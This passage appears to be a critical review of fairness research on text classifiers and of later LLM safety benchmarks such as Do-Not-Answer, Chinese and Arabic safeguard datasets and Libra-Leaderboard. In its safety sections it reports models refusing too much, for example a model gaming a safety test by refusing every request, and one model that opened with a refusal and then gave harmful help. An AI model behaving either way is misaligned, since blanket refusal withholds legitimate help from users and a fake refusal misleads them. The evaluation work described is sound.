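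Balanced training performs best on Bios, where it is about as fair as the discriminators and two points more accurate. It is also more accurate than training without debiasing, which is surprising because the test biographies have the same gender skew as the original training data. In *Balancing out Bias*, the method had lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Han and colleagues attribute the change to better tuning and model selection, but I would want an independent replication before relying on the result.

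DTO gives more weight to a gain in accuracy than to an equal gain in fairness, because the methods are further from perfect accuracy than from perfect fairness. For the diverse discriminators on Moji, a one-point gain in accuracy improves the score about 2.5 times as much as a one-point gain in fairness.

A single score also doesn't show how a method performs at other settings. For example, the table doesn't show that the augmented diverse discriminators did better than the other methods on Moji with stronger debiasing. It also doesn't show that the loss-difference method could be much fairer than the others on Bios at a similar accuracy, which is why Han and colleagues thought it might be the best choice there.

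### How much tuning matters

*Balancing out Bias* reported a gap of 18.5 points on Moji for the diverse discriminators. The gap was 30.6 points in Shen and colleagues' loss-difference paper, which used them as a baseline, and 9.6 points in FairLib. The FairLib version was also the most accurate of the three, so a different trade-off between accuracy and fairness can't explain its smaller gap.

Shen and colleagues had tried only seven values for the strength of the adversarial term. With FairLib's more extensive tuning, their method loses its reported advantage over adversarial training. In their paper, its gap on Moji was about 20 points smaller than that of the diverse discriminators. In FairLib, its gap is 10.8 points, compared with 9.6 for the diverse discriminators, and it is slightly less accurate. The ranking also reverses on Bios, where their method's gap fell from 12.8 to 11.1 points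 and that of the diverse discriminators fell from 16.8 to 9.4.

The published FairLib paper reports how much each method's DTO improved over earlier results. On Moji, INLP improved by 15.9 points, a single discriminator by 7.4 and balanced training by 6.3. The group's newest methods improved less, with the contrastive loss gaining 0.7, the loss-difference method 0.3 and the augmented diverse discriminators nothing. One would expect this pattern if researchers tune their latest method carefully and run older ones with whatever settings they already have. Much of the apparent progress between 2018 and 2022 may therefore have come from better tuning.

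### Choosing a measure and a model

Even when researchers tune all debiasing methods equally, the ranking can depend on how they reduce results across many groups and classes to one number and which version of each method they compare. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) examined both choices in *Fair Enough*.

They start with two versions of a Bios classifier, saved at different points in the same training run. For paralegals, one version's true positive rates are more equal across the four combinations of gender and economic status, but all four rates are lower than the other version's. Which version is fairer therefore depends on what one wants to measure.

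*Fair Enough* divides the calculation into two steps, combining groups within each class and then combining classes. Before the first step, one has to choose whether to use the groups' scores, the gaps between them or their ratios. Rates of 10% and 20% have the same gap as rates of 80% and 90%, but in the first case one group does twice as well as the other. Most ways of combining the numbers $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ are then versions of the generalised mean:

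$$M_p = \left( \frac{v_1^p + v_2^p + \cdots + v_n^p}{n} \right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and with $p = 2$ it is the root mean square that Baldwin's group uses across classes. As $p$ grows, the largest value gets more weight, and in the limit only the maximum counts. For scores, where low values are the concern, a negative $p$ emphasises the worst-served group.

The paper proposes a checklist for fairness research. Researchers would report the distribution of classes and groups in the data, the performance measure, whether they compare scores, gaps or ratios, and how and why they combine results across groups and then across classes. The paper also suggests publishing a table of true against predicted labels for each group. For Bios with four groups, this takes only about 3,000 numbers, which others could use to compute most other fairness measures.

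To test the effect of model selection, they applied four methods to four-group Bios and used development data to choose a version of every method under each of seven rules. The table gives the chosen versions' DTO on test data, with the best in each row in bold.

| Selection rule | INLP | One discriminator | Diverse discriminators | Augmented discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
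| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by at least 5 points | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
| Highest accuracy with fairness up by at least 10 points | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 5 points | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Highest fairness with accuracy down by at most 10 points | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |

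Each method wins at least once, so a researcher could make any of them look best by choosing the right rule. But some of these wins are probably noise. When selected for accuracy, INLP had a fairness score of 62.4% on the test data but only 54.4% on the development data, where its DTO was the worst of the four. On the development data, INLP doesn't win under any rule, though the other three still share the wins.

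Selecting for fairness alone can also produce a useless model. The version of INLP selected this way has a perfect fairness score but an accuracy of 29.8%, the same as labelling everyone a professor would give, since professors make up about 30% of the biographies.

*Fair Enough* proposes a measure that does not require selecting a model. It is the area under a curve that plots the best fairness a method can reach, with any setting, at each level of accuracy. The diverse discriminators score 44.5, the augmented discriminator 44.0, the single discriminator 43.6 and INLP 39.8.

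The diverse discriminators lead by only half a point, which a method could also gain by being one point fairer at every accuracy between 30% and 80%. The paper gives no error bars for the areas, and describes the augmented discriminator as better under most conditions, despite its smaller area. The whole area also counts performance at accuracies nobody would accept in practice. The paper suggests computing only the part of the area above a chosen accuracy or fairness, which seems more useful but means choosing a threshold again.

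### Different data and overlapping groups

A ranking on Moji and Bios may not hold for data with a different skew. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* tested eight methods by changing the training data while keeping the test data fixed. A parameter $\alpha$ moves the training data from its original distribution $P$ towards a balanced one $Q$, and beyond it:

$$P' = (1 - \alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

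If women are 90% of nurses in the original data, they are 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and 10% at $\alpha = 2$.

No debiasing method was best in every setting. On Moji, changing the link between dialect and sentiment made little difference to most methods as long as happy and sad tweets were equally common. When one sentiment was much more common, the best results came from reweighting and a variant of the loss-difference method that also evens out the loss between classes. On Bios, when only the gender skew within professions changed, the single and diverse discriminators did best. FairBatch crashed when some combinations of profession and gender became so rare that a training batch contained no examples of them.

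Han and colleagues also tested the methods on predicting a number, the positivity of Facebook posts on a scale from 1 to 9, with the author's gender as the protected attribute. INLP raised the fairness score from 85.2% to 88.5%, while every other method stayed within 0.7 points of no debiasing. Their conclusion that existing methods can substantially improve fairness on this task therefore holds only for INLP. They suggest that the other methods, which are more complex than INLP, overfitted the small dataset.

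Rare combinations become a bigger problem when there are several protected attributes. In *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases* (2021), Subramanian, Han and colleagues studied "gerrymandering", where a model is fair for each attribute separately but not for their combinations. Suppose a model recognises 90% of cases for white men and women of colour, but 70% for white women and men of colour. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 80% for men, women, white people and people of colour, so checking gender and race separately would show no difference.

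Subramanian and colleagues tested INLP and a constrained model that limits how far each group's true positive rate can differ from the overall rate. They trained each with either separate attributes or combinations of them. One dataset contained tweets labelled for hate speech and for the author's gender, age, location and race. Four attributes with two values each give 80 overlapping groups, from those defined by one attribute, such as women, to those defined by all four.

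Using all 80 groups helped INLP on this dataset. With a performance loss of up to 10% allowed, the average difference between a group's rate and the overall rate fell from 7.6 points to 5.4, compared with 10.2 without debiasing. For the constrained model, using all the groups raised the average difference from 3.1 points to 4.7 but cut the largest from 27.4 to 15.0. The paper describes the version with all 80 groups as fairest on both measures, but its figures show this only for the largest difference. On biographies of nurses and surgeons, the constrained model did best overall with separate attributes.

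*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) cites the study as showing that methods based on separate attributes are prone to gerrymandering. On hate speech, the results for the worst-served group fit this claim for both INLP and the constrained model. On the biographies, the claim fits INLP's results for the worst-served group, where using all the groups cut the largest difference from 29.1 points to 22.4, but it doesn't fit the constrained model's results. The worst-group figures for hate speech are uncertain because the test set has only about 5,000 tweets, and a small group's true positive rate depends on its few hateful tweets.

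## From classifier fairness to safety tests for large language models

The classifiers in these experiments chose from a fixed list of labels, so researchers could count each group's right and wrong answers. A large language model writes free text, and many questions people ask it have no single right answer. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) started instead from a set of requests that a responsible model should not carry out. Han and Baldwin were two of its five authors.

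### Prompts that a model should refuse

*Do-Not-Answer* has 939 English prompts in five risk areas, based on a 2021 classification by Weidinger and colleagues.

| Risk area | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Information hazards, such as revealing private data | 248 |
| Malicious uses | 243 |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 176 |
| Misinformation | 155 |
| Harms from relying on a chatbot or treating it as human | 117 |

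The third area has 95 prompts about stereotypes and unfair discrimination, 53 about toxic language and 28 about adult content. Stereotypes and discrimination, which the Melbourne group had studied since 2018, account for about one in ten of the dataset's prompts.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft questions for each kind of harm. Some drafts were templates, such as a question asking why a certain ethnic group is always lazy, with the group left blank. The researchers filled the blanks with names, races, religions, genders and organisations. If a question could be innocent, such as how to scare someone, they added a harmful context or dropped the question.

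Three people then read 5,634 responses from six models and marked each as harmful or harmless, settling disagreements by discussion. They also recorded whether the model refused, disputed the premise, gave both sides, answered with a disclaimer, said it didn't know, or simply complied. Normally, only complying counted as harmful, but there were 34 exceptions. ChatGLM2, for example, sometimes began with a refusal but then gave the harmful help.

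LLaMA-2 gave the fewest harmful responses (3), followed by ChatGPT (14), Claude (16), GPT-4 (23), Vicuna (52) and ChatGLM2 (85). LLaMA-2's three failures were all replies that sounded too human, such as a promise to keep a user's secrets. When prompts contained stereotypes, all six models typically disputed the premise. These models date from 2023, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Reading thousands of responses is slow, so Wang and colleagues also tested two automatic judges. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 98.4% of the time, and Longformer, a much smaller model that they trained on those labels, agreed 98.1% of the time. But only 193 responses were harmful, so labelling every response harmless would have matched the human labels 96.6% of the time. GPT-4's F1 score, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, was 87.1%, and Longformer's was 80.4%. Still, both judges ranked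 the six models almost exactly as the human readers had.

A bigger problem is that a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The fairness score has a similar weakness.

### Language, region and harmless questions

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models*, added harmless questions to detect models that refuse too much. They translated the English prompts, replaced foreign names and places with Chinese ones, and added questions on politics, history and other sensitive regional topics. For each question, they then wrote a variant that makes the same request less openly and a harmless variant that keeps the alarming words, such as a question about which laws govern the hunting of endangered species. The full set has 3,042 questions, and they used GPT-4 to evaluate the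 answers of five models.

| Model | Harmful answers, general risks | Harmful answers, regional topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21 | 25 | 46 |
| Baichuan2 | 25 | 37 | 62 |
| ChatGLM3 | 22 | 50 | 72 |
| Xverse | 28 | 50 | 78 |
| LLaMA-2 | 15 | 113 | 128 |

The models seldom refused the harmless questions outright. LLaMA-2, the safest model in English, came last in Chinese. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it is less proficient in Chinese. But LLaMA-2 gave the fewest harmful answers to the general questions, which were also in Chinese, and it came last only because of the regional ones.

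For those, GPT-4 was instructed to take China's official position and judge, for example, whether a statement would suit a Chinese official or might affect social stability. The ranking therefore partly measures how far each model's answers agree with the Chinese government. This is a very different kind of safety from declining to help a poacher, though it may be useful to a company that must comply with Chinese regulations.

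*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (Ashraf, Wang and colleagues, again including Baldwin, 2024) made the choice of viewpoint explicit. Of its 5,799 questions, 2,726 came from the Chinese set, with local references replaced, and 3,073 were new questions about the Arab world. On controversial topics, GPT-4o judged each answer once from a government's viewpoint and once from the opposition's. For instance, when the Arabic model Jais denied that the Lebanese government ignores corruption, the answer counted as safe from the government's viewpoint and harmful from the opposition's.

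On the regional questions, GPT-4o marked 77.5% of Llama 3's answers as harmful from the government's viewpoint and 53.1% from the opposition's. Its own answers had the lowest rates of the five models, at 54.9% and 33.5%. GPT-4o may be lenient when judging its own answers, so its ranking as the least harmful is somewhat uncertain.

Ashraf and colleagues report that 25–56% of Arabic responses were harmful, compared with under 4% in English and Chinese. Much of this difference could come from the measurement. Regional questions make up 53% of the Arabic set but only 10% of the Chinese one, and the model judging the responses changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In a check on the same 300 Arabic responses, the published error rates imply that a human annotator found 31 harmful, GPT-4 flagged 11, and GPT-4o flagged 42, nearly four times as many as GPT-4.

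These two changes probably don't explain the whole difference. On the general questions alone, the five models' rates in Arabic ranged from 14.5% to 35.3%, while the rates in the Chinese study were about 1% or less. But the two studies tested different models, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining difference is due to the language.

A dataset for a whole language can also miss differences among its speakers. Ashraf and colleagues note that theirs may not capture the variety of Arabic dialects and countries, or the range of views among governments and among their opponents. Yuxia Wang, an author of all three datasets, made a related point in MBZUAI's *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives* (2025): someone who writes to a model in Chinese may not be culturally Chinese. Moji's "race" labels have the same weakness because they also infer a person's group from their language.

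Newer benchmarks are designed to be more specific. *SalamahBench* (2026) evaluates the safety of Arabic models by dialect and category of harm. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which has 51,745 test samples in Chinese, criticises existing Chinese datasets for coarse categories and too few disguised or culturally specific requests.

### Ranking models on safety and capability

Adding harmless questions is one way to stop a model from winning by refusing everything. Another is to score its usefulness as well. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Libra-Leaderboard*, ranked 26 language models by combining a capability score with a safety score based on 57 datasets. If $x$ is capability and $y$ is safety, both from 0 to 1, the overall score is

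$$S = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{(1-x)^2 + (1-y)^2}{2}}$$

This is the same kind of distance as FairLib's DTO, except that capability replaces accuracy and safety replaces fairness. With DTO on the same 0–1 scale, $S = 1 - \mathrm{DTO}/\sqrt{2}$, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ only ensures that a model with zero capability and zero safety gets an overall score of zero.

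For example, take two hypothetical models with the same average:

| Model | Capability | Safety | Average | DTO | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The lopsided model falls short by 0.10 and 0.50. The mean of the squares is 0.13, and its square root is about 0.36. Subtracting this from 1 gives 0.64. A simple average would give the two models the same score. The root mean square of the scores themselves, which Li and colleagues also considered, would put the lopsided model first, at 0.73 against 0.70.

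Haonan Li, LibrAI's chief technology officer, said in MBZUAI's *Highlighting LLM safety* (2025) that the score penalises a gap between capability and safety, and that models should try to reduce this gap. Under the formula, the overall score rises more when the weaker of the two scores improves. For the lopsided model, a small gain in safety raises it five times as much as an equal gain in capability. But a wider gap doesn't always lower the overall score. If the balanced model's capability rose to 1.00 while its safety stayed at 0.70, the gap would grow, but the overall score would rise to 0.79.

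The safety score covers 57 very different datasets, including BBQ, which tests for bias in answers to questions, and two other tests of stereotyping. If all the datasets count equally, a model that failed BBQ completely would lose less than two points out of 100. *Fair Enough* had asked fairness researchers to explain how they combine results across groups and classes, and the same question applies here. The models averaged above 0.9 on about a third of the tests, so those tests probably do little to distinguish between them.

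### Harmful answers and unequal service

Measuring a TPR gap requires the correct label for every test example and the group that the person belongs to. A safety test needs only a prompt, a response and a judge who decides whether that one response is harmful.

A model can therefore pass a safety test and still serve some groups worse than others. Suppose an assistant refuses every prompt in *Do-Not-Answer*, and answers 90% of ordinary medical questions correctly when people write in Standard American English but only 70% when they write in African American English. Its safety score would be perfect despite the 20-point gap in accuracy. The test wouldn't detect the gap because it has no ordinary questions with right answers and doesn't vary who is asking.

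The prompts about discrimination don't solve this, since they mention groups but don't represent questions from their members. Researchers could still use them to check whether a model is more willing to insult one group than another. Wang and colleagues broke their results down by model and type of harm but not by group, and LLaMA-2's three harmful responses would have been far too few to compare groups.

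Refusing risky prompts is also weak evidence that a model is unbiased. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), models that declined some *Do-Not-Answer* prompts still produced highly toxic text when audited for bias.

Other researchers have continued to measure differences between groups directly. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) compared language model responses across four combinations of race and gender. Accuracy was lowest for Black women, whose results also varied most with the wording of the prompt. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how demographic cues affected eleven models. The average effect was 8.1 times as large in the most biased model as in the least biased. The models also differed in the kind of bias they showed. DeepSeek's responses, for example, changed more with religious appearance than with gender or race. According to the study,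 a single bias score would hide such patterns.

Researchers still study dialect, the subject of the Moji experiments. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed the winners of a best paper award at this year's AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

*aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, also compares a model's predictions between social groups. It includes these differences in a separate fairness score, which makes poor fairness results easier to notice than if they were averaged into a general safety score.

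### What the authors say carried over

Some links between the fairness and safety work are explicit. An appendix to *Do-Not-Answer* notes, citing the group's earlier papers, that first names can reveal gender and race and so affect a model's predictions. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the names in their templates across combinations of gender and race. This resembles the group's balancing of training data, but applies to test questions. The paper also cites the group's fairness research as work on one specific risk, and the Chinese dataset paper cites the work on diverse discriminators in the same way.

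Han described the connection more broadly in MBZUAI's *AI Startup Spotlight Series* (2024), calling the five years of research that included FairLib "AI safety research". Han said this interest was first prompted by two systems, an Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against women and COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending that was biased against some groups of defendants. Both are problems of group fairness. Han also recalled taking the idea for LibrAI to Baldwin, who was ready to join.

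The topics of Baldwin's talks changed between 2022 and 2024, but the talk listings don't explain why. In October 2022, Baldwin spoke at Tokyo Tech on "Fairness in Natural Language Processing" (*AiTech Seminar*, 2022). VinAI's *Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, the abstract of a talk with the same title, notes that models typically perform worse for minorities and lists problems in choosing and evaluating models as a topic. By July 2024, the abstract in the University of Edinburgh's *Friday, 19th July* listed model safety and multicultural abilities among Baldwin's topics but didn't mention fairness between groups. NII's *Safe, open, locally-aligned language models*, the abstract of a talk on safety testing, open models and the forthcoming leaderboard, doesn't mention it either.

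An abstract leaves out most of a talk, so this doesn't show that Baldwin lost interest in fairness. MBZUAI still lists algorithmic fairness among Baldwin's research interests. In an opinion piece for *Intelligent CIO Middle East*, Baldwin expected AI to bring "overwhelmingly positive changes to humanity" if people develop it well.

The link between DTO and the leaderboard's score is an inference. Han and Baldwin worked on both, and the formulas differ only in scale. Li and colleagues call theirs a "distance-to-optimal-score" method, but they don't cite FairLib or the group's other fairness papers. Measuring the distance to an ideal point is also a common idea, so they may not have taken it from the earlier work.

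The debiasing methods don't appear in the three dataset papers or the leaderboard. The safety tests need only a model's answers, but discriminators and balanced training require control over how the model learns, which outside researchers don't have for commercial models such as GPT-4.
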